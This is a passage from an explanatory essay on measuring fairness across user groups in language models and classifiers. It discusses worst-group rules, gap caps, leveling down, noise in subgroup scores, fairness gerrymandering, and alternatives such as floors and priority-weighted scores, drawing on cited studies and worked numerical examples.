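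They also describe their method as helping badly matched groups "without degrading well-aligned ones". An average and a minimum can't establish that. If three groups' scores change from 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, both figures rise even though the best-served group's score falls.

### Feedback from real groups of people

The main MaxMin-RLHF tests used GPT-4 in place of human users. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, instead asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers on gender-related topics, and trained seven models on the ratings of different groups. Training on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than training on men's. Answers were more emotionally aware after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and after training on white participants'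 ratings than on Black participants'. The differences were small, between three and five percentage points.

These results can't show which groups gained or lost, because GPT-4o-mini, not members of the groups, scored the trained models' answers. Its scores mostly agreed with those of human experts, but the groups had already disagreed about the original answers. For example, conservative participants found those answers more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and they might also have rated the new answers differently from GPT-4o-mini.

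How the developers handled disagreement among raters made a bigger difference. Raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models, while training on the majority's verdict lowered it by 0.158 and training only on unanimous ratings by 0.039. Keeping every rating provides about three times as much data as keeping one verdict per answer, but averaging the ratings also leaves one per answer and still lowered toxicity by 0.229. Discarding minority opinions therefore seems to have made the models worse by this measure. The experiment didn't measure any benefit to the majority from discarding them.

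### Choosing among 55 system prompts

Training against several reward models is expensive and can be unstable, as *MPO* (2025) points out. A developer can avoid it by changing only the system prompt. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO*, start from a fixed pool of prompts and use a worst-group rule to choose among them. They did this for medical questions and for consumer finance:

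1. GPT-5.4 wrote 55 system prompts for each subject, covering 11 aims, such as completeness or practical detail, in five wordings each.
2. The researchers phrased each of 60 questions in 24 ways, and each way of asking counts as a group. In finance, the groups combine English or Chinese, high or low financial literacy, high or low assets, and a direct, confused or mistaken way of asking.
3. Five models answered every version under every prompt.
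4. GPT-5.4-mini scored each answer on three measures: whether it watered down the information, how complete it was, and how easily the user could act on it. Lower scores are better, so the scores are losses.
5. For each model and subject, a linear program then gave each prompt a weight, using a third of the questions. The other two thirds served as a test.

With 24 groups and three measures, each prompt has 72 average losses. Write L for a prompt's loss on one of these 72 pairs and w for its weight. The program makes t as small as possible, subject to two conditions:

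- For each of the 72 pairs, w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₅₅L₅₅ is at most t.
- The average of these 72 weighted losses is at most 1.005 times the average loss of the best single prompt.

The weights in the prompt mixture are nonnegative and sum to 1. Suppose one prompt has losses of 1 and 3 for two groups, and another has losses of 3 and 1. Each prompt alone has a worst-group loss of 3, but using each half the time gives both groups an expected loss of 2. Each user still gets an answer from only one prompt. In one test question, someone with little financial knowledge asked about family trusts. The prompt with the best average scored 4, 4 and 2 on the three measures, and the prompt with the largest weight scored 1, 1 and 2. But that weight was only 0.506, so the user would get the better answer about half the time.

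All the extra protection for the worst group comes from the 0.5% allowance. No mixture can have a lower average loss than the best single prompt, so without the allowance the program would have to use that prompt, unless others tied with it. The allowance limits leveling down but doesn't rule it out. If the average loss is 2, the average can rise by 0.01, or 0.72 in total across the 72 pairs. That whole increase could fall on one well-served group, as long as its loss stayed below t. Like plain maximin, the program has no rule for breaking ties.

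Compared with no system prompt, the constrained mixture reduced the mean loss on the test questions by 13.1% overall and by 13.2% for the worst quarter of the 72 pairs. It reduced the single worst loss by 13.7%. The table compares these results with those of three other ways of choosing, calculated from the test results for each model and subject.

| How the prompts were chosen | Overall mean | Worst quarter | Worst case |
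|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt with the best average | −12.9% | −11.9% | −12.2% |
| Single prompt with the best worst case | −12.2% | −11.6% | −12.3% |
| Mixture, no limit on the average | −11.9% | −12.7% | −13.6% |
| Mixture, average within 0.5% | −13.1% | −13.2% | −13.7% |

Compared with no system prompt, this looks like a gain for nearly everyone, although a loss for some well-served group might not show in the summary figures. Most of the gain came from simply having a good prompt. Choosing a prompt by the average alone reduced the worst-case loss by 12.2%, and the worst-group mixture added only about 1.5 percentage points to that reduction. Applying the maximin rule to single prompts barely improved the worst case and did slightly worse on the other two figures.

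Overall, the limit on the average did not leave the worst-served groups worse off. On the questions used to choose the weights, a mixture without the limit can't have a higher worst-case loss than one with it, because there are more options to choose from. But on the test questions, the unconstrained mixture had a higher worst-case loss in four of the ten combinations of model and subject. For Gemma on finance, it had a mean loss of 1.757 and a worst-case loss of 2.156, against 1.692 and 2.043 for the constrained one. Removing the limit had made average quality worse in exchange for protection that didn't carry over to new questions, probably because the worst of 72 averages, each based on 20 questions, is partly a matter of chance. In the other six combinations, the unconstrained mixture had a lower worst-case loss and usually a higher mean loss, which is more like a real trade-off between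 the two.

Compared with the best prompt by average, the mixture also trades some scores for others. Xu and colleagues found that slightly more individual scores got worse than improved, but the improvements were larger. The mean loss changed by −0.007 in finance and +0.002 in medicine, so the gains and losses almost canceled out. The trade arises because one mixture has to serve all 24 groups. Some of it may be avoidable, since a chatbot can easily tell English from Chinese and use a different prompt for each.

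### Fine-tuning on the worst-matched personas

The losses in the prompt study were small and spread out. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) found much larger losses after training models on the groups they matched worst. The models answered a World Values Survey question, "How important is God in your life?", on a scale from 1 to 10, as each of 63 personas. Each persona combined a country (China, Slovakia or the United States) with a sex, an age group and an education level. A model answered 100 times for each persona, and the researchers compared its answers with those of real survey respondents who fit the description.

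The measure is the average distance the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones, divided by the maximum of nine steps. For example, 37% of American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education answered 10, while the Polish model Bielik-11B answered 5 about 90% of the time. The distance was 0.365, or a little over three steps.

Bielik's five worst-matched personas were all American. Czolgowski and Iyasele fine-tuned the model on the most common answers that these groups had given to 236 other survey questions, none of them about religion. The distance fell for all five, by 16.8% on average. For the other 58 personas, it rose by an average of 0.019, which was not statistically significant. The results by country look quite different:

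| Personas | Number | Average change in distance | Improved | Worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American, used in training | 5 | −0.058 | 5 | 0 |
| American, other | 12 | +0.008 | 6 | 6 |
| Slovak | 23 | −0.032 | 20 | 3 |
| Chinese | 23 | +0.077 | 3 | 20 |

The training had pushed Bielik's answers upward for everyone. This moved them closer to the answers of the Americans it targeted and of Slovaks, who answer fairly similarly, but 52% of Chinese respondents had answered 1. The distance for Chinese personas grew by about half on average. After training, the five worst-matched personas were all older Chinese people, and the largest distance had risen from 0.365 to 0.439. By that measure, a maximin rule would prefer the original model to the one trained on the groups it served worst.

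The test for side effects missed this because it checked only whether the average change across the 58 personas differed from zero. Gains for Slovaks canceled out much of the loss for Chinese personas. If the gains and losses had been equal, the average for those 46 personas would have been zero, however large the changes. Changes in opposite directions also increase the spread of the results, which makes any given average harder to distinguish from chance. Such a test is therefore less likely to detect a problem when a method moves more errors from one group to another.

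The average rise of 0.019 across 58 personas adds up to about 1.10, nearly four times the 0.29 that the five targeted personas gained in total. The rise wasn't statistically significant, so the test couldn't rule out chance, but that doesn't show that the side effects were small.

Some groups gained and others lost, but it isn't clear that the losses were necessary. The prompt states each persona's country, so a model could in principle learn to raise its answers for Americans without changing them for Chinese people. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest adding constraints to protect the other groups during training, but they didn't test this.

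The same procedure backfired on Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model. Its five worst-matched personas, which the training should have helped, were all Chinese. The distance grew for four of them, and the average across all five rose by 13.9%. It also grew for 16 of the 18 other Chinese personas. The match improved for 15 of the 17 American personas, although the model had already matched Americans better.

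All of this is based on one question about religion, and a model can match a group's answers without giving its members good answers. But the statistical problem would be the same for any score.

### Reducing one bias at a time

Side effects also appear when developers target a kind of stereotype rather than a group of users. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four debiasing methods to ten models, each time targeting one category of stereotype (gender, race, religion or profession). After each of the 160 attempts, they tested the model on all four categories with StereoSet, a benchmark in which a model can continue a passage with a stereotype, its opposite or an unrelated sentence.

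Their main score combines coherence with lack of bias. Coherence, C, is the percentage of cases in which the model finds one of the two relevant sentences more likely than the unrelated one. The stereotype score, S, is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 50 is ideal. The combined score is

C × min(S, 100 − S)/50.

A model with a coherence of 90 and a stereotype score of 70 gets 54. A model that chooses at random gets slightly less, 50, because its coherence is poor. It would be ideal if judged by the stereotype score alone.

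The combined score improved significantly in the targeted category in only 20.6% of the attempts. In the other categories, it fell significantly in 31.5% of the measurements. Some attempts traded less stereotyping in one category for more in another. But the average attempt to reduce stereotypes about professions lowered the score for professions by 3.16 points. Attempts aimed at race lowered the score for race by 1.70 points and the score for professions by 3.20.

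For those categories, the interventions on average made even the targeted category worse, so they did not trade a gain in one category for losses in others. This resembles the face classifiers that got worse for both men and women, though the parallel is imperfect because StereoSet's groups, like BBQ's, aren't the users. The models also had at most seven billion parameters, and the smaller ones generally lost more coherence, so larger models may lose less.

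A model can have a low stereotype score and still have this kind of damage. BiasEdit, a method that changes some of a model's internal weights, reduced stereotyping in the targeted category in 72.5% of its runs, more often than any other method. It also produced the three largest reductions in untargeted categories, but in one of those three, coherence fell by more than 20%.

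## How the choice of groups changes the verdict

Czolgowski and Iyasele's fine-tuning harmed the Chinese personas, but averaging over all 58 personas hid the harm. Any rule about group scores can miss harm in the same way, because the choice of groups determines which losses the scores can show. The choice can even determine which group counts as better off.

### A badly served fifth in the better-off group

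Suppose groups X and Y are the same size, a model scores 90 for X and 78 for Y, and an evaluator caps the gap between them at 6 points. The model scores 94 for 80% of X's members but 74 for the other 20%, who perhaps write in a regional dialect. The table shows two ways to meet the cap without improving anyone's answers.

| Model | X overall | X, stronger 80% | X, weaker 20% | Y | Gap between X and Y | Gap among all three |
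|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 94 | 74 | 78 | 12 | 20 |
| Weaker 20% degraded | 84 | 94 | 44 | 78 | 6 | 50 |
| Stronger 80% degraded | 84 | 86.5 | 74 | 78 | 6 | 12.5 |

If the weaker fifth's score falls from 74 to 44, X's overall score falls to 84 and the model passes. The worst-served people now get far worse answers than anyone got before. Mittelstadt and colleagues call a group advantaged if the model performs better than average for it. X meets that definition, but its weaker fifth was worse served than Y from the start. The change looks like ordinary leveling down when only X and Y are compared, but when the weaker fifth is counted as a third group, the change harms the worst-off group and benefits no one.

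A maximin rule doesn't solve this, because with two groups the lowest score is Y's 78 in all three rows and the models tie. The rule can even favor harming the weaker fifth. Suppose a developer could raise Y from 78 to 80 by letting the weaker fifth fall from 74 to 64. The worst-group score would rise by two points with two groups but fall by ten with three.

Both degraded models in the table lower the average by the same amount, so the average gives no reason to spare the weaker fifth. There is also reason to expect the loss to fall on them when a cap applies to recall or selection rates, because accuracy-maximizing methods change the least certain decisions first, and a group that the model serves badly probably has more of those.

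Training can have a similar effect. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, point out that small groups contribute little to the average loss and so tend to have higher losses. If a gap penalty cuts X's weight from 0.5 to 0.1, the weight on its weaker fifth falls from 0.10 to 0.02. A model with limited capacity can then handle that fifth's dialect badly with very little increase in its training loss.

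Hashimoto and colleagues also worry that badly served users will leave and that later models will then have even less data from them. If all of the weaker fifth left, X's score on live traffic would rise to 94 without anyone getting a better answer.

### Merging and splitting groups

A developer who can choose the groups may be able to pass a gap cap without changing the model. Model D, the best of the five invented models for most users, scores 95, 82 and 74 for groups that make up 60%, 25% and 15% of users. Its 21-point gap fails a 10-point cap. If the developer merges Groups 1 and 3, the merged group scores 90.8, the gap to Group 2 is 8.8 points, and D passes. Its worst-group score also rises from 74 to 82.

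If the scores are exact, splitting a group can't raise the worst score or narrow the gap, because the group's average lies between the averages of its parts. This is a reason to use fine-grained groups and to choose them before anyone has seen the scores.

However, splitting can go too far. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) note in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* that if critics may define groups afterwards, they could accuse any imperfect classifier of being unfair to the people it misclassified. Its accuracy for that group is zero, so every imperfect model would have a worst-group score of 0 and a gap of 100 points. A gap cap would reject them all, and a maximin rule would rank them all equal, including models deliberately made worse.

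### The number and size of groups

Finer groups also have fewer test items each. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80% in every group. With 100 items per group, each measured score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/100), or 4 points. The expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is about 1.13 standard errors (4.5 points) with two groups and about 3.73 (14.9 points) with 20.

| Groups | Test items per group | Expected gap | Expected worst score |
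|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 1.4 | 79.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 4.5 | 77.7 |
| 20 | 100 | 15 | 72.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 43 | 56 |

With 20 groups of 100 items, a model that is equally accurate on every group fails a 10-point gap cap more than 90% of the time. With two groups of 100, it fails about 6% of the time. If 2,000 items are split into 100 groups instead of two, the same model's expected gap rises from about 1 point to 43.

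Worst-group scores are just as sensitive to the number of groups. A model with a true accuracy of 76% in each of two groups has an expected worst-group score of about 73.6%, which is higher than the 72.5% expected from a model with a true accuracy of 80% in each of 20 groups. Evaluators therefore shouldn't compare worst-group scores from tests with different numbers of groups.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found this upward bias in every measure of disparity they examined, including the difference and ratio between the best and worst groups. An audit with 40 language groups and 15 age groups could therefore make a model look more unequal by language than by age when it isn't. They warn that a developer who retrains a model to remove a false gap will probably make it worse for every group, which would be leveling down with no worse-off group to justify it.

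They propose correcting the variance of the group scores, because its bias has a simple formula. If K groups have measured scores Y₁, Y₂ and so on, with mean Ȳ and standard errors σ₁, σ₂ and so on, the corrected variance is

Σₖ(Yₖ − Ȳ)²/(K − 1) − Σₖσₖ²/K.

The formula subtracts the average squared standard error from the observed variance. For 20 groups with equal true scores and standard errors of 4 points, the observed variance averages about 16, so subtracting about 16 leaves a result close to zero. If the observed variance were 25, the corrected variance would be 9, which means the true scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points. When the correction gives a negative number, Lum and colleagues report zero.

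An interval around this estimate needs a further correction. Analysts often compute intervals by bootstrapping, which means resampling the test items many times and recalculating the result. Each resample adds noise to what is already in the scores, so Lum and colleagues subtract roughly twice as much as they do for the estimate itself. They simulated 100 groups of 50 people with equal true performance. The usual 95% intervals, with or without the single correction, never contained the true variance of zero, while the double-corrected intervals contained it 99.7% of the time.

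The correction also changed a result on the Adult census data. A classifier's true positive rate had seemed to vary clearly by race and by age, but after the correction the intervals included zero. The data were too sparse to tell whether the classifier worked equally well for everyone, since the oldest age group was only 0.1% of the test set.

The correction applies to the variance, so it doesn't directly fix a cap on the gap between the best and worst groups. An evaluator who wants to keep such a cap could compare the measured gap with the gap expected from chance alone, which is about 15 points in the example with 20 groups.

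### Intervals for small groups

Another approach is to report an interval for each group and judge the model by one end of it. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, use

m ± 1.64 × √(m(1 − m)/n),

where m is a group's measured accuracy and n is its number of test items. Their optimist's measure is the lowest upper end among all the groups, and their pessimist's measure is the lowest lower end. The optimist assumes that a model is good enough until the data show otherwise, while the pessimist assumes the opposite.

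The choice between the optimist's and pessimist's measures affects whether a developer wants more test data. If a model gets half of a group's 20 questions right, the interval runs from about 32% to 68%. With 1,000 questions and the same accuracy, it runs from about 47% to 53%. The optimist's measure uses the top of the interval, so the extra questions lower the group's figure from 68% to 53%, and a developer may prefer not to ask them. The pessimist's measure uses the bottom, so they raise the figure from 32% to 47%.

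Himmelreich and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the optimist's measure, but it didn't appear in their tests on 18 standard datasets. As they added training data from the weakest group, the optimist's figure generally rose because the model itself improved.

The simple interval also does not account for the number of groups. In the example with 20 equal groups, the expected worst score is 72.5, and the upper end of its interval is 79.8, just below the true score of 80. A cautious adjustment for 20 comparisons raises the upper end to about 85. Himmelreich and colleagues say their method needs an extension of this kind that also handles people who belong to several groups.

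### Gerrymandering across attributes

Checking more attributes can still miss disadvantaged groups if each attribute is checked separately. Kearns and colleagues imagine a population divided evenly by race and gender, and a classifier that gives a positive decision only to Black men and white women. Half of each race and half of each gender get a positive decision, so the classifier looks equal by race and by gender, but no Black woman or white man gets one. The paper calls this fairness gerrymandering, whether or not it is intentional.

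Leveling down can produce the same pattern. In this invented example, the four groups are the same size.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Younger English speakers | 90 | 90 |
| Older English speakers | 90 | 70 |
| Younger Swahili speakers | 70 | 70 |
| Older Swahili speakers | 90 | 90 |

Before the change, English speakers average 90 and Swahili speakers 80, while older users average 90 and younger users 80. Afterwards, all four averages are 80, so the gaps by language and age are gone. Nobody's answers have improved, and a second group now gets answers as bad as the first group's.

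According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later experiments by Kearns and colleagues found that common fairness methods often satisfy limits for groups defined by a single attribute while still treating intersectional groups very unequally.

### Auditing many overlapping groups

Kearns and colleagues propose testing every group that a fixed family of rules can define. For selection rates, they multiply a group's share of the population by the difference between its rate and the overall rate, and require the result to be at most γ for every group. They test false positive rates the same way, but count only people whose correct label is negative.

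There are far too many groups to check one by one. But if a group gets unusual decisions, its members' protected attributes help predict those decisions, so the auditor can look for a rule that predicts the classifier's decisions from those attributes alone. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is as hard as a well-known learning problem, which no efficient method can solve in every case under standard assumptions. Ordinary regression often works in practice, though.

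Training is a game like the one in minimax training, but with an auditor in place of the regulator. The auditor penalizes the group with the largest violation. Kearns and colleagues tested the method by predicting which of 1,994 US communities had high rates of violent crime. The auditor could define a group by any weighted combination of 18 attributes, mostly about race. The classifier's error was about 0.21 when no violation was allowed and about 0.12 when γ was 0.025.

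These figures don't show which communities bore the extra errors, so we can't tell from them whether the result was a trade or leveling down. The constraint allows leveling down, because a classifier that gives everyone the same label satisfies it for every possible group. In this experiment, labeling every community low-crime would have had an error of about 0.30, which is higher than the strictest classifier's error.

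Applying the same weighting to the accuracy scores of X and Y gives a largest violation of 4.0 points in the original model, because the stronger part of X is 40% of all users and scores 10 points above the average of 84. Degrading the weaker fifth raises the largest violation to 5.2, while degrading the stronger part of X lowers it to 2.2. An audit with a limit of 3 would therefore reject the model that harms the weaker fifth, but it would also reject the original model and pass the one that gives the best-served users worse answers.

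Weighting by size also makes the verdict depend on how much of the data comes from each group. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted difference is 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007, so the model passes if the limit is 0.01. If the evaluator collects more data and the group becomes 20% of the sample, the weighted difference rises to 0.14 and the same model fails, assuming the two accuracies stay the same. Himmelreich and colleagues object that weighting discourages data collection and lowers the standard for small groups, which may be those that most need protection. Kearns and colleagues include the weight because very small groups have too little data for precise estimates.

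### Training without group labels

Developers often don't know which groups their users belong to. Hashimoto and colleagues replace group labels with a guess at the size of the smallest group. Their version of distributionally robust optimization considers many ways of reweighting the training examples and minimizes the worst resulting average loss. If the guess is 10%, this worst average is an upper limit on the average loss of any group making up at least 10% of the data.

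In practice, the method sets a threshold η and minimizes the average of

(loss − η)²

over all examples, counting zero for any loss below η. With a threshold of 1, losses of 0.2, 0.5, 1.5 and 3 contribute 0, 0, 0.25 and 4. The training therefore concentrates on whatever the model handles worst, and it would notice X's weaker fifth even if nobody had thought to define that group.

Hashimoto and colleagues describe situations like X as the worst case for their method. When a well-served group contains a badly served minority, the method works to improve a group whose average is already good, and its limit for whole groups is loose. This is a drawback for someone who wants to improve the worst group average, but an advantage for someone worried about hidden subgroups.

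Like maximin, the method allows leveling down among people who are already served well. In the example above, raising the loss of 0.2 to 0.9 would carry no penalty, because both values are below the threshold. The method can also give extra weight to bad data as if it came from a badly served group. Questions with wrong answer keys have high losses, but training harder on them helps nobody.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on text autocompletion. They trained simple language models on tweets in African-American English and Standard-American English, then paid people to retype tweets with the models' help and rate the experience from 1 to 5. They used these ratings to simulate how user numbers and satisfaction would change over time. Compared with ordinary training, the method raised median satisfaction for the African-American English tweets from 3.7 to 4.0, and the share of people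 who would keep using the system from 0.70 to 0.85. Both figures fell slightly for Standard-American English.

Participants' comments suggested that they valued help with slang more than help with common words, a preference the training loss doesn't measure. Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for high-stakes decisions such as loans, partly because the groups it implicitly protects may not be the ones that have historically faced discrimination.

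### Which groups ought to count

An evaluator could use groups protected by discrimination law, other groups that matter socially, or any set of inputs a model handles badly. Legally protected classes have the advantage that a developer can't choose them to suit the results. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, reviews the usual objections that such classes are coarse, can miss people who face several kinds of discrimination at once, and leave out groups the law doesn't yet cover.

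*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) argues for counting overlapping groups because systems of oppression interact. On this view, a Black woman's situation isn't just the sum of what happens to Black people and what happens to women. Some intersectional measures combine the gap between groups with the level of their scores.

The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are combined. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, one attribute with three values, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities, excluding age. Testing each group on 100 questions would take 259,200 answers. Himmelreich and colleagues still hold that a fairness measure should apply at least as strict a standard to disadvantaged groups as to others, a requirement they call minimal justice. This is weaker than the priority view because it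 requires only equal weight.

Theories of justice are usually about individuals, but Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2024), in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?*, use an example to explain why groups should matter. In it, six people are equally talented and motivated but earn different hourly wages.

| Distribution | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed | €10, €30, €50 | €20, €40, €60 |
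| Separated | €40, €50, €60 | €10, €20, €30 |

Both distributions contain the same six wages, so maximin and leximin rank them equally when applied to individuals. But in the separated distribution, everyone in group B earns less than everyone in group A. Hertweck and colleagues think that group comparisons should detect this kind of pattern but don't replace a judgment about how individuals fare.

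For maximin, they suggest looking at the worst-off 5% of all individuals, then checking whether the worst-off 5% of each group fare about equally well. If everyone in Y has a 78% chance of a right answer, X is the worse-off group by this check, because its worst-off 5% have a 74% chance. An evaluator would need many answers per person to estimate these chances, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Requiring the two figures to be equal would also bring back the problem with gap caps, because lowering Y to 74% would meet the requirement.

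If a group can be any set of inputs the model handles badly, evaluators don't have to decide in advance who matters. Someone whose unusual punctuation confuses a chatbot gets bad answers whether or not people who punctuate that way form a social group. This approach works well for finding faults, but a low score on an arbitrary set of questions may only mean that the questions are hard. A rule that compares groups needs some reason to think the model should serve them equally well, and a group's history and social position can provide one. A pointless loss is objectionable even without such a reason, because it is just as pointless when it falls on people who share no recognized identity.

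### Names, dialects and personas as stand-ins

Evaluators of language models often can't observe which group a person belongs to, so they infer it from a name, a dialect or a self-description. Random mistakes in this inference make gaps look smaller. Suppose two groups of the same size have true scores of 90 and 70, and the evaluator puts 20% of each into the other group. The measured scores are then 86 and 74, so the true gap of 20 points is measured as 12 and passes a 15-point cap.

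Other mistakes can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) finds that when an audit uses each person's probability of belonging to a group, the estimated disparities can be badly wrong if the average probability is far from the group's true share.

Grouping users by a stated cue has a different weakness, because most people don't state the cue. Suppose 150 of 1,000 users have little schooling, but only 30 of them mention it. The model scores 70 when someone mentions it and 80 otherwise. A developer could close this gap by lowering the score for everyone else to 70. The 30 who mentioned it would gain nothing, and the other 120 would lose ten points along with the remaining users. The evaluation would record this as a loss to the better-off group, although that group includes four-fifths of the people the test was meant to protect. Teaching the model to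 ignore the cue would raise the score for the 30 to 80 without lowering anyone else's.

Some groups in these tests are ways of asking a question, not groups of people. Xu and colleagues, who chose system prompts using 24 ways of asking each question, say that only the signs of low health or financial literacy have a clear fairness interpretation. Differences in phrasing mainly test the model's robustness. The same person may ask a direct question one day and a confused one the next, so worse answers to direct questions don't harm a separate, better-off group.

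Personas can also misrepresent the people they name. Occhipinti and colleagues describe a Reddit comment that four women rated for offensiveness. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale, and one found it very offensive. When Llama 70B rated the comment using the persona of a woman, it gave a probability of 84% to "not offensive at all" and almost none to the top of the scale. Four raters are too few to establish what women in general think. But across the whole study, combining two attributes in a profile worsened the mismatch with minority groups' offensiveness ratings, so more detailed personas aren't necessarily more accurate.

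A model can match the preferences of a whole population and still misrepresent the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, imagine two groups of equal size, one in which 80% of people prefer option A and one in which 20% do. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts that half the population prefers A. They recommend using demographic labels to define and check a reference population, but not to assume that its members share one view.

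Collecting questions from real users who report their own group would avoid some of these problems, though the people who volunteer may not be typical. Tests with human participants can also use stand-ins for a group's members. In the autocompletion experiment, Hashimoto and colleagues assigned participants to a dialect by giving them tweets to copy, so the ratings for African-American English didn't necessarily come from people who speak it.

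## Floors, priority weights and no-harm tests as alternatives

A gap cap can reward making a model worse for the groups it serves well, and a plain maximin rule doesn't penalize doing so. To avoid both problems, an evaluator can set a minimum score for every group, give extra weight to low scores, or forbid losses compared with an earlier model. An evaluator can also use a measure that combines the gap between groups with the level of their scores, but this can still reward leveling down.

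The table applies a floor of 74 and a no-harm test to the five invented models. A model fails the no-harm test if any group does worse than under model A.

| Model | Group 1 (60%) | Group 2 (25%) | Group 3 (15%) | Average | Floor of 74 | No harm compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 78 | 70 | 84.0 | fails | (baseline) |
| B | 80 | 78 | 70 | 78.0 | fails | fails |
| C | 84 | 79 | 74 | 81.25 | passes | fails |
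| D | 95 | 82 | 74 | 88.6 | passes | passes |
| E | 75 | 75 | 74.5 | 74.9 | passes | fails |

### Floors

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose replacing parity with minimum rate constraints. Every group must reach a minimum selection rate, recall or precision, and the developer picks the most accurate classifier that meets this requirement. Lowering Group 1's score can't lift Group 3 over a floor, so a developer who has A gains nothing by turning it into B. But the floor alone doesn't penalize that change. With a floor of 70, all five models pass, and only the accuracy comparison puts A ahead of B. With a floor of 74, the developer would pick D.

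On the Adult census data, Mittelstadt and colleagues gave each sex its own cutoff. As they enforced demographic parity more strictly, men's selection rate kept falling. When they raised the minimum selection rate instead, men's rate stayed the same until women's rate matched it, and then both rose together. A minimum true negative rate produced much the same pattern.

The floor usually reduced accuracy more than parity did for the same degree of equality, because it ruled out rejecting borderline men, which would have sacrificed little accuracy. In the earlier lending example, avoiding such rejections nearly doubled the loss of correct decisions. A lower floor reduces accuracy less. When Mittelstadt and colleagues raised women's selection rate only as far as ordinary parity would have, and left men's unchanged, the classifier was more accurate than under parity, but a gap remained.

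These results come from training data, used because test data would have made the curves noisier, so they show how a floor works but not how well it holds for new people. In *OxonFair*, a standard method removed the gap in recall between groups on the training portion of the same census data, but left a gap of 8.8 points on the test set. Choosing the cutoffs on held-out data left a test gap of 1.1 points. A developer who checks a floor only on training data could similarly overestimate how well it holds for new people.

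Cutoffs rarely help with accuracy, where the closest equivalent of a minimum rate is bounded group loss. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, define it for models that predict a number. The developer minimizes the average loss, subject to

average loss for group a ≤ ζₐ, for every group a.

The relaxed minimax algorithm of Diana and colleagues uses this rule with the same ζ for every group, and it chose D when it limited every group's error to 26%. Agarwal and colleagues also allow a separate limit for each group. Separate limits could help when one language's test is harder than another's, but they also let a developer hold a language to a lower standard because data for it is scarce.

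They also suggest using the limit as a diagnostic. If no model can get a group's loss below ζ, the developer needs more data on that group or more informative features. Leveling down can always satisfy a gap cap, so a cap would not reveal this need.

### Who sets the floor, and what happens above it

To set a floor, someone has to decide what score is good enough. Mittelstadt and colleagues regard this as a moral decision that developers shouldn't settle by mathematical convenience, and they call for local discussion of how much harm is acceptable. *OxonFair* likewise assumes that the people who design an algorithm aren't always the right people to set policy. A developer that chooses its own floor can choose one its model already meets, such as 70 for A.

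An outsider may set the floor too high. None of the five models reaches 75 for Group 3. If the floor were 75 and the developer withheld the model from everyone, all three groups would lose a service they might have found useful, and the floor would have caused leveling down. Withholding the model makes sense if wrong answers are so dangerous that a model with 74% accuracy is worse than no model. The floor therefore has to depend on what the questions are about, and it probably needs to rise as models improve.

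Under a floor rule, differences between scores above the floor have no effect, as with scores above the lowest under maximin. An evaluator who uses the rule to choose between models, and not just to screen them, therefore needs a second step, such as maximizing the average.

A floor on a group's average can also hide what happens to its members, as Hertweck and colleagues point out. Suppose the floor is 70% correct answers. If 95% of a group's users get correct answers 69% of the time and the rest get them 95% of the time, the group averages 70.3% and passes, even though almost all of its users are below the floor. If 95% of another group's users get correct answers 71% of the time and the rest get them 40% of the time, that group averages 69.5% and fails, even though almost all of its users are above the floor.

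As an alternative, Hertweck and colleagues suggest requiring that a minimum share of each group's members, say 90%, reach the threshold. This rule allows one group to have 90% of its members above the threshold while another has 100%. They think someone who sees injustice in that difference should compare the shares directly, but they acknowledge that requiring equal shares brings back the risk of leveling down.

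### Priority weights

A priority-weighted score counts gains at every level, but counts them for more when a group's score is low. It uses the same kind of formula as the priority view in ethics,

w₁g(s₁) + w₂g(s₂) + …,

where g, as before, always rises but flattens out at higher scores. The rule therefore favors every Pareto improvement and counts every case of leveling down as a loss.

Choosing how quickly g flattens is difficult. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) lists three standard ways of combining people's scores: the average, the geometric mean (also called Nash welfare) and the minimum. In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a family of functions that connects them. In this family, g(s) is s^ρ/ρ, or log s when ρ is 0, for any ρ up to 1. A ρ of 1 gives the average, and as ρ falls the rule approaches maximin.

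To make the totals comparable, the next table replaces each one with the score that would give the same total if every group had it. That score is (w₁s₁^ρ + w₂s₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ).

| Model | ρ = 1 (average) | ρ = 0 (geometric mean) | ρ = −5 | ρ = −20 | Worst-group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84.0 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 76.2 | 70 |
| B | 78.0 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 75.5 | 70 |
| C | 81.25 | 81.2 | 80.7 | 79.1 | 74 |
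| D | 88.6 | 88.2 | 86.0 | 80.5 | 74 |
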